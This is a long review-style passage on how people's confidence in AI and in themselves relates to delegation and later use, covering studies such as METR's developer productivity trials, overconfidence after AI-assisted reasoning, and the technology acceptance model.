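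A confidence rating can already be out of date when someone gives it, which makes it a less reliable guide to their next choice. If someone has lost faith in the AI but leaves their rating at 70, their decision to answer the next question themselves will seem unrelated to their opinion of the AI. Studies that rely on such ratings may therefore underestimate how much people's opinions of the AI affect whether they use it.

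### From one task to the next

Biswas and colleagues found that people who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3.0 points higher at the start of the next in their main statistical model, and 4.3 points higher in a simpler one. They conclude that people carry their beliefs about an AI from one kind of work to another.

But some people think well of AI in general and would rate it highly before and after any task. In the same experiment, people who scored one point higher on a five-point questionnaire about trusting automation started each task with ratings 8.4 points higher. When the researchers looked only at changes within each person, the carry-over almost disappeared. A rating 10 points higher at the end of one task then predicted a rating only 0.4 points higher at the start of the next, with a standard error of 0.5.

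That check underestimates carry-over, because each person moved to a new task only twice. Suppose a man happens to start his second task with an unusually high rating. He will probably finish it high too, since ratings rarely change, and then start the third task closer to his usual level. This high finish followed by a lower start hides any carry-over.

The random order of the tasks allows a better test, because general optimism about AI can't explain a difference that depends on which task came before. People's first rating on a task was 0.88 points higher for each 10 points of the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task. So experience does carry over, but the effect is small. Coming from a task where the AI was right 90% of the time instead of 30% would raise the first rating by only about five points.

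Biswas and colleagues consider any carry-over irrational because the AI's accuracy on grammar was unrelated to its accuracy with pictures, but the participants couldn't have known that. If an unfamiliar assistant gets seven out of ten grammar questions wrong, it seems reasonable to expect somewhat less of its travel plans.

### Choosing between oneself and the AI

The researchers then tested whether each rating predicted the next choice. The table gives coefficients for letting the AI answer, with standard errors in brackets.

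| Ratings in the model | Confidence in the AI | Self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI only | 1.82 (0.32) | – |
| Self-confidence only | – | −1.12 (0.35) |
| Both | 1.92 (0.32) | −1.54 (0.34) |
| Self-confidence only, first trial of each task | – | −0.23 (0.62) |

In the paper's introduction, the researchers write that self-confidence did not predict delegation once they controlled for beliefs about the AI, but in the abstract they write that it did. The results support the abstract. With both ratings in the model, the coefficient for self-confidence is −1.54, more than four times its standard error and further from zero than when self-confidence is the only rating. This would happen if people who rate themselves highly also tend to rate the AI highly, because the ratings' opposite associations with delegation would partly cancel out when the model includes only one of them.

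The abstract also describes beliefs about the AI as the main driver of delegation, but the evidence for that is weaker. The coefficients of 1.92 and −1.54 are close in size, and with standard errors above 0.3, the difference in size could easily be due to chance.

If people make the comparison Lee and Moray describe, only the gap between the two ratings matters, so their coefficients should be similar in size and opposite in sign. The event-planning study found a similar pattern, with both ratings about equally related to whether people asked for advice.

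Even when the two ratings differ, other reasons can still strongly affect the choice. Each coefficient gives the change in log odds across the whole scale from 0 to 100, so a 10-point difference in confidence in the AI changes the log odds by 0.19. Suppose someone is equally likely to answer themselves or let the AI answer. If their confidence in the AI were 10 points higher, their chance of letting it answer would be 55%. If their self-confidence were also 10 points lower, it would be 59%. Someone who always chose whichever of the two they thought more likely to be right would let the AI answer every time.

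Delegation also depended on the task. At the same level of confidence in the AI, the odds of delegating were 2.3 times as high for travel planning and 3.2 times as high for pictures as for grammar. People may have wanted to avoid the work of planning a trip. They may also have felt less able to do it, which this model can't rule out because it did not include self-confidence.

Only the last row of the table isolates ratings from before the task. Self-confidence at that point did not reliably predict who would answer the first question. But there were only 720 first trials, and the 95% interval, about −1.4 to 1.0, includes both zero and the −1.12 from the full data. The result therefore doesn't show that ratings become more useful once people have tried the task.

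As in the event-planning study, these coefficients combine differences between people with differences within the same person. The reanalysis did not include the delegation models, so these are the original estimates.

### Which rating matters more?

By contrast, *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which people's self-confidence determined whether they accepted the AI's suggestions, and their confidence in the AI did not.

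*Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022) covers 100 people who each solved 30 chess puzzles. For every puzzle, people chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move and got feedback on it. Then they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. During the experiment, the AI's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% for some people and rose from 20% to 80% for the rest.

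Chong and colleagues also found that people often blamed themselves for the AI's mistakes and fell into a "vicious cycle" of relying on an AI that performed badly. A player who follows a poor suggestion loses confidence in their own chess and becomes more likely to follow the next one.

Differences in feedback may explain much of the disagreement. Chess players got feedback on their final move, so a player who rejected a suggestion might never find out whether it was any good, and one who accepted a bad suggestion saw a poor result for a move he had made himself. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people saw the AI's answer next to the correct one after every trial, even when they had answered themselves. They could track the AI's accuracy separately from their own, which gave them a better reason to act on their opinion of it.

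Poor feedback may also make the two ratings harder to tell apart. *As Confidence Aligns* reports that people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence an AI displayed, and that this happened less when people learned immediately whether their decisions were correct. A self-confidence rating may therefore partly reflect a person's reaction to the AI.

The studies also differ in what they count as reliance. Biswas and colleagues asked people to choose whether they or the AI should answer. The chess players had already picked a move and had to decide whether to give it up, so confidence in the move was an obvious reason to keep it. They could also examine the AI's suggestion itself, which made their general opinion of the AI less important.

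It isn't entirely clear whether people saw the AI's answer before making that choice. According to the original paper, the answer appeared only in the feedback afterwards, but according to the reanalysis, people saw it before choosing. The original question asked whether to let the AI answer, which fits the first description better. If that description is right, people had only their expectations to go on, and it makes sense that ratings of the AI mattered.

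But people's opinion of the AI can still matter when they answer first. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), people solved a problem, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision, much as in the chess experiment. People who had just reported higher trust in the AI were more likely to switch to its answer on the next problem. These participants learned after each problem whether the AI had been right, so this result favours the explanation based on feedback. The researchers did not test trust against self-confidence, which might have mattered just as much.

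The complexity of the task seems a weaker explanation. Complexity could matter in chess, where a position allows many moves and a weak player may be unable to judge a suggestion and so go by how sure he feels. But if it were decisive, confidence in the AI should have mattered least for travel planning, the most complicated of the three tasks that Biswas and colleagues used. Instead, it mattered least for pictures, with a coefficient of 1.18, compared with 1.42 for travel and 2.10 for grammar. The researchers suggest this is because people already delegated the picture task so often. The AI's accuracy also differed between the tasks, so these figures can't isolate the effect of complexity.

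A researcher could test the feedback explanation by repeating the chess experiment and telling half of the players, after every puzzle, how good the AI's suggestion had been. If the explanation is right, confidence in the AI should predict those players' choices better than the other half's.

### How closely trust and reliance go together

If people decide whether to use an AI by comparing it with themselves, their ratings of the AI alone should predict poorly who will use it. Suppose a lawyer gives an AI system 80 out of 100 for drafting contracts and herself 90, while a trainee gives the system 60 and himself 30. The trainee has more reason to use the system, despite rating it lower than the lawyer does, because he thinks it drafts better than he does.

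*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the evidence on automation in general. It uses "dependence" for what people do with the automation, which is called reliance here. Across people, the average correlation between trust and dependence was "quite low", so those who trusted a system more did not necessarily use it more. In experiments that changed how reliable a system was, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A company that improves its AI system and sees trust go up will therefore probably see a smaller increase in use.

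This is the most direct pooled evidence on the question, but it covers many kinds of automation, including alarms and diagnostic aids, and the results may differ for conversational AI. Researchers also measure dependence in different ways. Patton describes some who count how often people act on a recommendation and others who track how long people look at the automation. Combining these measures could make the average correlation lower than it would be for any one of them.

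Individual studies of AI advice have found weak to moderate links between ratings and use, with the correlation of 0.425 in the fact-checking experiment at the higher end. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), an experiment with dermatologists, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved towards the AI's advice, a correlation of about 0.24. Dermatologists with more trust were more likely to take up correct advice, but also more likely to give up a correct judgement of their own. The paper reports that trust explained 24.1% and 21% of the variation in these two outcomes, but the test statistics printed beside those figures correspond to only about 6% and 4%. The larger figures are probably correlations misreported as percentages of variation.

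Reliance can also change when trust does not. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people an aid for identifying colours. Its reliability rose from 50% to 100% during the task for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. People's use of the aid followed its reliability, but the two groups' trust ratings did not differ at any stage. By contrast, in the review by Patton and Wickens, trust responded to reliability more strongly than behaviour did.

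Srinivasan and Thomason report much higher correlations, from 0.80 to 0.95, between trust after one problem and accepting the AI's answer on the next. In their experiment, 60 people answered science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. Everyone did 30 problems and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after each. The analysis included only problems on which the person's first answer differed from the AI's, since people nearly always kept an answer that the AI agreed with. One of the larger gaps was among doctors, who accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

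These correlations look so strong because of how the researchers calculated them. They pooled all the decisions that people made at each level of trust, worked out the share of switches at each level and then correlated those shares with the levels. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions. In this invented example, people make 100 decisions at each of four levels of trust:

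| Trust (0 to 10) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions to switch to the AI's answer | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 |
| Decisions to keep one's own answer | 65 | 55 | 45 | 35 |

The four shares rise in a straight line with trust, so their correlation with trust is 1. Across the 400 individual decisions, the correlation is only 0.22, because many people with low trust switch and many with high trust don't. Guessing "switch" at trust levels of 6 and 8 and "keep" at 2 and 4 would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing without the ratings.

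Pooling also mixes differences between people with changes within each person, so the correlation could be strong even if nobody's choices changed when their own trust rose or fell.

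## How accurate are people's ratings after working with AI?

People can give an AI system similar ratings before and after a task and be wrong both times. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, followed 16 experienced software developers through 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers forecast that AI would cut their task time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

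These estimates most resemble ratings of confidence in usability, since they concern how well someone works with the system. They are also harder to get right than a rating of how a task went, because a developer who does a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it.

### METR's 2025 trial

The developers did their usual work on large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task.

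When the coin flip allowed AI, the developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The data come from February to June 2025, so the results apply to the tools available then.

At the end of the study, each developer gave a single estimate of how much AI had changed the time their tasks took. This was a global rating, whereas the two forecasts they had made earlier for every task were local.

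METR also averaged the two kinds of rating differently. It calculated the 24% reduction in the forecasts by comparing the average forecast time with AI, about 85 minutes, with the average forecast time without AI, about 112 minutes. For the later estimates, it averaged the developers' own ratios and gave more weight to developers who had completed more tasks.

The method of calculating the reduction can matter a lot. If a developer expects AI to cut one task from 20 minutes to 10 and to make no difference to another that takes 180, the total falls from 200 minutes to 190, or 5%, but the average of the two percentage reductions is 25%. The small difference between 24% and 20% therefore doesn't show that the developers became slightly less optimistic.

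To measure the actual effect, Becker and colleagues used the time developers recorded for each task and adjusted for how long they had expected it to take:

log(time) = α + β × AI allowed + δ × log(forecast without AI)

"AI allowed" is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. The change in time is e^β − 1, which was 19%. Without the adjustment, tasks took 34% longer with AI, partly because the coin flips happened to allow it on tasks the developers had expected to take slightly longer.

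The developers recorded their own times, so the researchers checked these against screen recordings. On the tasks they could compare, the slowdown was 24% by the developers' records and 25% by the recordings. The developers had timed individual tasks accurately enough to show a slowdown, yet they believed AI had sped them up.

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones to some extent. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. Their average forecast was far off only for tasks with AI. The published averages imply that these tasks took about 135 minutes, against a forecast of 87, while tasks without AI took about 100 minutes, close to the forecast of 106.

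Experts outside the study made the same mistake. On average, 34 economics experts predicted that AI would reduce the time by 39%, and 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%.

The slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In a post about how it presented the results, METR calls people's poor estimates a more robust finding than the slowdown. Even if AI had added only 2% to the time, the developers' later estimate would still have been off by 22 percentage points.

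### Why AI may have slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The developers knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to help with.
- The projects were large and complex, with more than a million lines of code on average.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor, and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.
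- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as why an odd line of code had to stay for the sake of older software.
- The developers were too optimistic about AI.

The evidence for each reason is tentative because it comes from interviews and small subsets of the tasks. For example, the slowdown appeared larger on familiar tasks, but the study was too small to establish such differences.

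If the last reason is right, the developers' wrong ratings helped cause the slowdown. They didn't have to use AI, and in the recordings of tasks that allowed it, they worked without it about 16% of the time. If they had known it was slowing them down, they could have stopped using it.

After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, though only 44% had used it before. This doesn't show whether they believed it saved time, because they may have liked it for other reasons. It can be reasonable to keep a tool that makes work slower but easier, and one developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference.

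### The February 2026 update

METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. In it, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, developers' forecasts | −24% | |
| Early 2025, developers' later estimates | −20% | |
| Early 2025, measured | +19% | +2% to +39% |
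| Late 2025, measured, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, measured, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so the results are compatible with no change in speed. METR still thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that its new estimates understate the benefit.

The reason is that developers' beliefs about AI affected who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

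This invented example shows how much such choices could matter:

| Tasks | Total time without AI | Total time with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks the developer submits | 600 minutes | 570 minutes | −5% |
| Four tasks the developer holds back | 1,200 minutes | 240 minutes | −80% |
| All ten | 1,800 minutes | 810 minutes | −55% |

An experiment on the submitted tasks would find a 5% reduction, though AI cuts this developer's total working time by more than half.

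METR's argument depends on developers being able to tell, to some extent, which tasks AI will speed up. If they can't, the tasks they hold back will be much like the ones they submit, and the estimate will barely change. The 2025 trial doesn't show whether they can. The developers were wrong about the average effect of AI (bias), but they may still have had some sense of where it would help most (sensitivity).

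Other changes make the two experiments hard to compare. METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others had trouble recording their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent (a system that carries out a task on its own) was running.

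### The May 2026 survey

Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and managers, and published the results in May. It asked how much more valuable their work was because of AI, where 2 times means twice the value they would have produced without it. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. For March 2027, people forecast 2.5 times.

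People could be right that AI makes them much faster without producing much more value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of days, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. The median answer about speed was 3 times, higher than any of the answers about value.

The survey answer of 1.3 times for March 2025 is close to what the developers in METR's trial believed in the same period. They thought AI had cut their time by 20%, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast, but their measured times imply that they worked at 0.84 times their usual speed. This doesn't prove the survey answers wrong, because they came from different people and concerned value rather than speed.

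Respondents gave all three figures in one sitting, so they probably meant the same thing by value each time. But anyone who believes AI is improving quickly would give rising figures, whatever had happened to their own work.

METR checked whether people's answers were consistent by asking about value in several ways. It found moderate correlations between the answers and removed 10 of the original 359 respondents because their answers looked unreliable. But people can give consistent answers and still be wrong if they start from the same mistaken belief each time.

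Seven people gave answers of 10x or more on at least two measures of value. METR could see public output from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave lower answers than any other group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic, but they may also have overcorrected, or AI may have helped less with their work.

Nobody can now check the figure for March 2025, because there is no record of what these people would have produced without AI. The forecast for March 2027 is easier to test. METR would like to survey the same people again, which would show whether they report the gain they expected. To find out whether the gain is real, researchers would also have to measure their work with and without AI.

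The respondents may not be typical either. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email took part, and those with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply.

### Estimates of one's own score

People's ratings of their own performance are easier to check when a test has correct answers. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test. Colombatto and colleagues cited this paper under an earlier title, *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*.

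Participants saw each problem next to a ChatGPT window running OpenAI's GPT-4o and had to send at least one message before answering. Before and after the test, they estimated how many problems they would solve with the AI, how many without it, and how many the AI would solve alone.

| Average score out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person with AI | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
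| The person without AI | 11.64 | 11.61 | 9.45 |
| The AI alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |

The measured score without AI comes from a different group, 3,543 people who had done the same problems in an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues. The AI's score is an average of 100 attempts.

Before working through 20 problems with AI, people overestimated how well they would do by about three points. Afterwards, they overestimated how well they had done by three and a half points, so doing the problems had not corrected their estimates. By contrast, when people in Pearl and colleagues' experiment solved fraction problems alone, their estimates afterwards were closer to their scores than their predictions had been.

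Some caution is needed with the estimates of the AI's score, because they vary too much to all be between 0 and 20. A few people must have entered impossible scores. But the estimates also rose in two groups whose answers look normal, from 16.5 to 17.7 among people who had scored 14 and from 16.3 to 18.0 among those with the highest scores.

The lowest-scoring group overestimated their scores the most. They solved 10.8 problems on average but thought they had solved 15.3, while the highest-scoring group solved 16 and thought they had solved 17.7. Overall, estimated and actual scores correlated at only 0.32, compared with 0.76 for the fraction solvers. This may be partly because AI brought people's scores closer together, which tends to lower a correlation.

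Ratings of single answers were slightly more informative. Average confidence was 82 out of 100 for correct answers and 77 for wrong ones, and AUROC2 averaged 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. For 36 of the 246 people, confidence did not separate correct answers from wrong ones at all.

### Does AI make people more overconfident?

In their second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues recruited a group that worked without AI and promised everyone a small bonus for accurately estimating their own score. The 245 people with AI solved 13.31 problems on average and thought they had solved 17.13. The 207 people without it solved 9.71 and thought they had solved 13.62. Both groups overestimated by almost four problems, despite the bonus.

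AI raised people's scores and their estimates by about the same amount, so it did not increase the average overestimate. Aalto University's news article about the version published in *Computers in Human Behavior* is headlined "AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance", which goes further than this comparison supports.

However, nobody can estimate a score above 20, which leaves less room to overestimate a high score. The AI group could have overestimated by at most 6.7 points on average, and the other group by 10.3. The AI group's average error was 57% of its maximum, compared with 38% for the other group. The researchers' statistical model for the first experiment, which accounts for this limit, also showed more bias with AI than without it. Whether AI made people more overconfident therefore depends on how one measures overconfidence.

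In another experiment, people who had used AI were underconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test of six problems. Those who had practised with AI alone, without the added feedback or rewards that other groups got, did 0.53 problems better than they had predicted, and those who had practised without AI did 0.93 better. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

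In Fernandes and colleagues' first experiment, people who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.21). This result gives no reason to expect that teaching people how AI works will make their ratings more accurate.

### When an AI displays its own confidence

People's ratings of their own answers can also shift towards the confidence an AI displays. In the *As Confidence Aligns* experiment, 270 people used facts such as age, education and occupation to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 judgements alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 more alone, and rated their confidence in each from 51% to 100%.

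In the middle 40 tasks, people gave their own judgement and confidence before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its displayed confidence averaged about 80%. People's own accuracy averaged 64% and did not change reliably over the experiment, but their self-confidence moved closer to the AI's confidence. After they went back to working alone, their self-confidence was still closer to the AI's than it had been at the start, though the effect had weakened.

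This shift towards the AI's confidence can make a person's bias worse or better. Suppose two people are each right 64% of the time, both before and after working with the AI. One person's average confidence rises from 70% to 75%, so her overconfidence grows from 6 points to 11. The other's falls from 90% to 85%, so his overconfidence shrinks from 26 points to 21.

Half of the participants were told after every judgement whether it was right, and their confidence moved less towards the AI's than the other half's did. By the last stage, their shift from the starting point was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.092). The shift clearly lasted among participants who got no such feedback.

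However, everyone saw an AI with the same average confidence. If most people started below 80% and practice alone made them surer, their ratings would also move closer to the AI's. A second group whose AI displayed, say, 60% confidence would have made it easier to separate the AI's influence from the effects of practice.

### Trust when the AI gets worse

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested how trust responds when an AI's advice gets worse and then recovers. Across four versions of the experiment, 131 people sorted images into two categories, such as real photographs and AI-generated ones. They first did this alone, then in a later session with advice that the researchers had made up but presented as an AI's. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45% in three successive blocks of 24 images, then 90% again.

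Trust rose after the advice got worse, according to the paper's abstract, but fell according to its results, discussion and conclusion. Peters also says trust fell, in *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a news item from TRR 318, the research centre behind the study.

The statistics don't settle whether trust rose or fell when the AI got worse. Given how the paper defines the comparison, the positive coefficient for the change in trust would normally mean a rise, but the researchers interpret it as a fall. A fall seems more likely because they describe one repeatedly. Someone could check this using the public data, but until then the study is poor evidence that trust rises when an AI gets worse.

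If trust did fall, it fell slowly. It showed no clear change after the block with 75% correct advice, only after the blocks with 60% and 45%. It also did not recover when the advice improved, although people's performance with the advice returned to its earlier level. Their last ratings would then have reflected the AI's earlier errors more than its current quality.

### Why experience may not correct a rating

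People may judge time partly by effort, which could explain METR's result. When developers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it waiting for the AI, reviewing its output or doing nothing visible on screen. Two hours that include several pauses may feel shorter than two hours of steady coding.

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a similar problem with judging quality, in which instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check their work. The behavior of Fernandes and colleagues' participants fits this account. About three quarters of their messages to ChatGPT were near copies of the problems, and 59% of participants described relying on it heavily. But neither study varied how much effort people felt, so the link between effort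 and wrong ratings remains untested.

Misattribution is another possible explanation. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found in *Searching for Explanations* that looking up explanations online made people rate themselves as better able to explain unrelated subjects. They seemed to mistake what they could find on the internet for what they knew.

The estimates in Fernandes and colleagues' first experiment don't fit this explanation well. If people had taken credit for the AI's reasoning, they should have raised their estimate of how they would have done without it. That estimate barely changed, from 11.64 before to 11.61 after, while their estimate of the AI's own score went up. Some people may have remembered their first answer and repeated it, but these figures suggest that people overestimated their joint score mainly because they overestimated the AI. Similarly, the event planners in Colombatto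 and colleagues' random-advice experiment rated the AI higher after seeing its advice, but their self-confidence didn't change on average.

Misattribution can't explain METR's result either, because the developers gave the AI credit for time it had not saved.

A lack of feedback has the strongest support as an explanation, because *As Confidence Aligns* varied whether people got feedback and found that it mattered. Without feedback, confidence can stay high while accuracy drops. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos, some with help from an AI that gave deceptive answers. The accuracy of those who had this help fell considerably, but their confidence stayed about the same.

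METR's developers got some feedback from recording how long every task took, but they would have struggled to see the slowdown in their own records. Each completed about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI, and judging by the forecasts, task lengths varied by around 70 minutes either side of the average. With so few tasks, chance alone would typically shift the difference between a developer's average times with and without AI by about 35 minutes, while a 19% slowdown on a task of just under two hours is only about 20 minutes.

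By the same rough calculation, a developer who compared only the two averages would need almost 200 tasks of each kind to reliably detect a slowdown of that size. METR detected it with 246 tasks in total because it pooled the developers' records and adjusted for difficulty. Someone who relies on memory has even less information and may fall back on what they believed before they started.

### When ratings do follow results

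Ratings are more likely to follow results when people learn the outcome and can connect it to the AI. Jones and colleagues studied conversations where a person and an AI assistant disagreed, and gave people feedback over four rounds. A helpful assistant persuaded people 80% of the time in the first round and 95% in the fourth, while an unhelpful one's success rate fell from 56% to 35%. People's ratings of the assistants at the end showed a similar pattern to these rates.

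But the feedback did not fully stop people from deferring to the unhelpful assistant. On a final question, where they were less sure of their own answers, they still chose its answer in 61% of disagreements. People can apparently learn that an assistant is poor and still defer to it when they feel unsure.

To make ratings more accurate, feedback also has to lead people to change them. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, people often kept the same ratings even after seeing whether the AI had been right.

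Ratings are also more accurate when the question is about something people can observe. The developers in METR's study recorded how long their tasks took, and their records agreed well with screen recordings. But they misjudged how much time AI had saved, which required imagining how long the work would have taken without it. Similarly, someone who has just used AI to write a contract summary can report how long it took and how many errors they found, but can only guess how long it would have taken alone and how many errors they missed.

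## Do early ratings predict how much people use an AI tool months later?

An inaccurate rating can still predict what someone will do. The developers in METR's trial wrongly thought AI had saved them time, and most of them kept using Cursor afterward, though they may have had other reasons.

The best-known attempt to predict use from people's opinions of a tool is the technology acceptance model, which the researcher Fred Davis developed for office software in the 1980s. It starts with two ratings. Perceived usefulness is how much a person thinks a tool would improve their work, and perceived ease of use is how little effort they think it would take. These ratings shape the person's intention to use the tool, and the intention shapes how much they use it. In simplified form:

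intention = a × usefulness + b × ease of use

use = c × intention + other influences

Ease of use is close to confidence in usability. Usefulness is broader than confidence in the AI, because it also depends on the user's job. A barrister who never drafts contracts might believe that an AI system drafts excellent ones and still have no use for it.

### After one hour and after 14 weeks

*User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw, 1989) followed 107 graduate business students who could use a word processing program. They rated the program and their intention to use it after a one-hour introduction and again 14 weeks later.

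| When students stated their intention | Correlation with use at 14 weeks | Share of the variation in use |
|---|---|---|
| After the one-hour introduction | 0.35 | 12% |
| At the end of the 14 weeks | 0.63 | 40% |

If you picked two of these students at random, the one with the stronger early intention would be the heavier user about 61% of the time, assuming both measures follow a bell curve. The figure would be about 72% with the later intentions, compared with 50% for guessing.

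Only the first correlation tests whether ratings predict later use, because by the end the students knew how much they had been using the program. The sample was also small, so the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.51.

Usefulness strongly influenced the students' intentions and explained more than half of the variation in them at the end of the 14 weeks. Ease of use had a small effect that faded over that period. The students' sense of what other people wanted them to do had no effect.

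Both correlations concern intentions, and ratings of the tool are less directly related to use. Suppose rated usefulness has a correlation of 0.7 with intention, and intention has a correlation of 0.35 with use 14 weeks later. If usefulness affects use only through intention, the correlation between usefulness and later use would be 0.7 × 0.35, or about 0.25. Rated usefulness would then account for about 6% of the variation in later use.

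### What people rate before they have tried a tool

The students had an hour's introduction, but people who rate a tool's ease of use before trying it have less to go on. Venkatesh and Davis studied where those ratings come from in *A model of the antecedents of perceived ease of use* (1996). In three experiments with 108 people and six computer systems, ease-of-use ratings depended at every stage on people's general confidence with computers. A system's actual ease of use affected the ratings only after people had worked with it.

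Suppose a company asks its staff to rate the ease of use of two AI assistants after reading only a description of each, and both average 4 out of 7. The company may learn little about either assistant from these ratings, because staff who are more comfortable with computers will tend to rate both higher. A real difference between the assistants will appear in the ratings only once people have tried them.

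An early rating of this kind may still predict who will use the tool, because people who are comfortable with computers may be quicker to take up any new software. It can't predict which of the two assistants will be more popular. Venkatesh and Davis also conclude that when people reject a system as too difficult, training that builds their general confidence may help more than a better interface.

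### Recorded and self-reported use

Davis and colleagues relied on the students' own reports of how much they used the program. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, which introduced the two rating scales, Davis also compared ratings with people's own reports of their current use and predictions of their future use. Such comparisons can make ratings look like better predictors than they are.

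People who like a tool may remember using it more often than they did, and people who dislike it may remember using it less. Some may also want their answers to seem consistent. This invented example shows what small errors of that kind can do:

| Employee | Usefulness rating (1 to 7) | Days of use in the log | Days of use reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 5 |
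| D | 6 | 8 | 10 |

Each employee's reported use is within two days of their logged use. Yet the ratings have a correlation of 0.61 with reported use and exactly zero with logged use, because the two employees who gave lower ratings reported too few days and the other two reported too many. Memory errors unrelated to the ratings would instead make the correlation smaller.

In *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, Szajna (1996) measured people's opinions of an email system and their intentions to use it, then used records to measure their actual use 15 weeks later. The model predicted intentions well, but she concluded that self-reported use may not be a fair substitute for actual use. She also suggested adding people's experience with the system to the model.

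Taylor and Todd also avoided self-reports. For *Understanding Information Technology Usage*, they surveyed 786 students who might use a computer centre, then monitored 3,780 visits over 12 weeks, about five per student. They compared the acceptance model with two versions of the theory of planned behaviour, a more general theory that also includes social pressure and how much control people feel they have. All three models explained the visits about equally well, so adding those two influences helped little.

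*Does the technology acceptance model predict actual use?* (Turner, Kitchenham and colleagues, 2010) reviews 79 studies and separates recorded use from self-reported use. People's intention to use a technology was usually related to their use of it, while their ratings of its usefulness and ease of use were less likely to be. The review counted how many studies found each relationship, which doesn't show how strong the relationships were. Still, this pattern is what you would expect if ratings of usefulness and ease of use affect use mainly through intention.

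### When experience falls short of expectations

The acceptance model was designed to explain why people start using a tool. Expectation-confirmation theory, which comes from research on why customers buy a product again, deals with whether they continue. Bhattacherjee (2001), in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance*, adapted it to software and tested it in a survey of online banking customers. In this version:

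1. People form expectations, then use the system.
2. They judge how well their experience matched those expectations, which is called confirmation.
3. Confirmation affects how useful they now think the system is.
4. Confirmation and usefulness together affect their satisfaction.
5. Satisfaction and usefulness affect whether they intend to continue.

The survey supported each of these links. But like the earlier studies, it measured people's intention to continue rather than their use. That intention also doesn't show how often they will use a tool, since someone can be determined to keep one that they open twice a month.

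The theory gives a reason why high early ratings might not lead to heavy use later. Suppose two accountants both rate an AI assistant's usefulness at 4 out of 7 after using it, but one had expected a 6 and the other a 3. The theory predicts that the second is more likely to continue, because the assistant exceeded his expectations and fell short of the first accountant's. High expectations may get people to try a tool but also make them quicker to abandon it.

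The prediction is less simple if expectations also affect how people experience the tool. According to Newcastle University's explanation of the theory, people may fall back on their expectations when a complex technology is hard to evaluate, and bad experiences affect satisfaction more than good ones. An AI system whose errors are easy to miss might therefore seem to meet high expectations for some time, until the user discovers a serious error.

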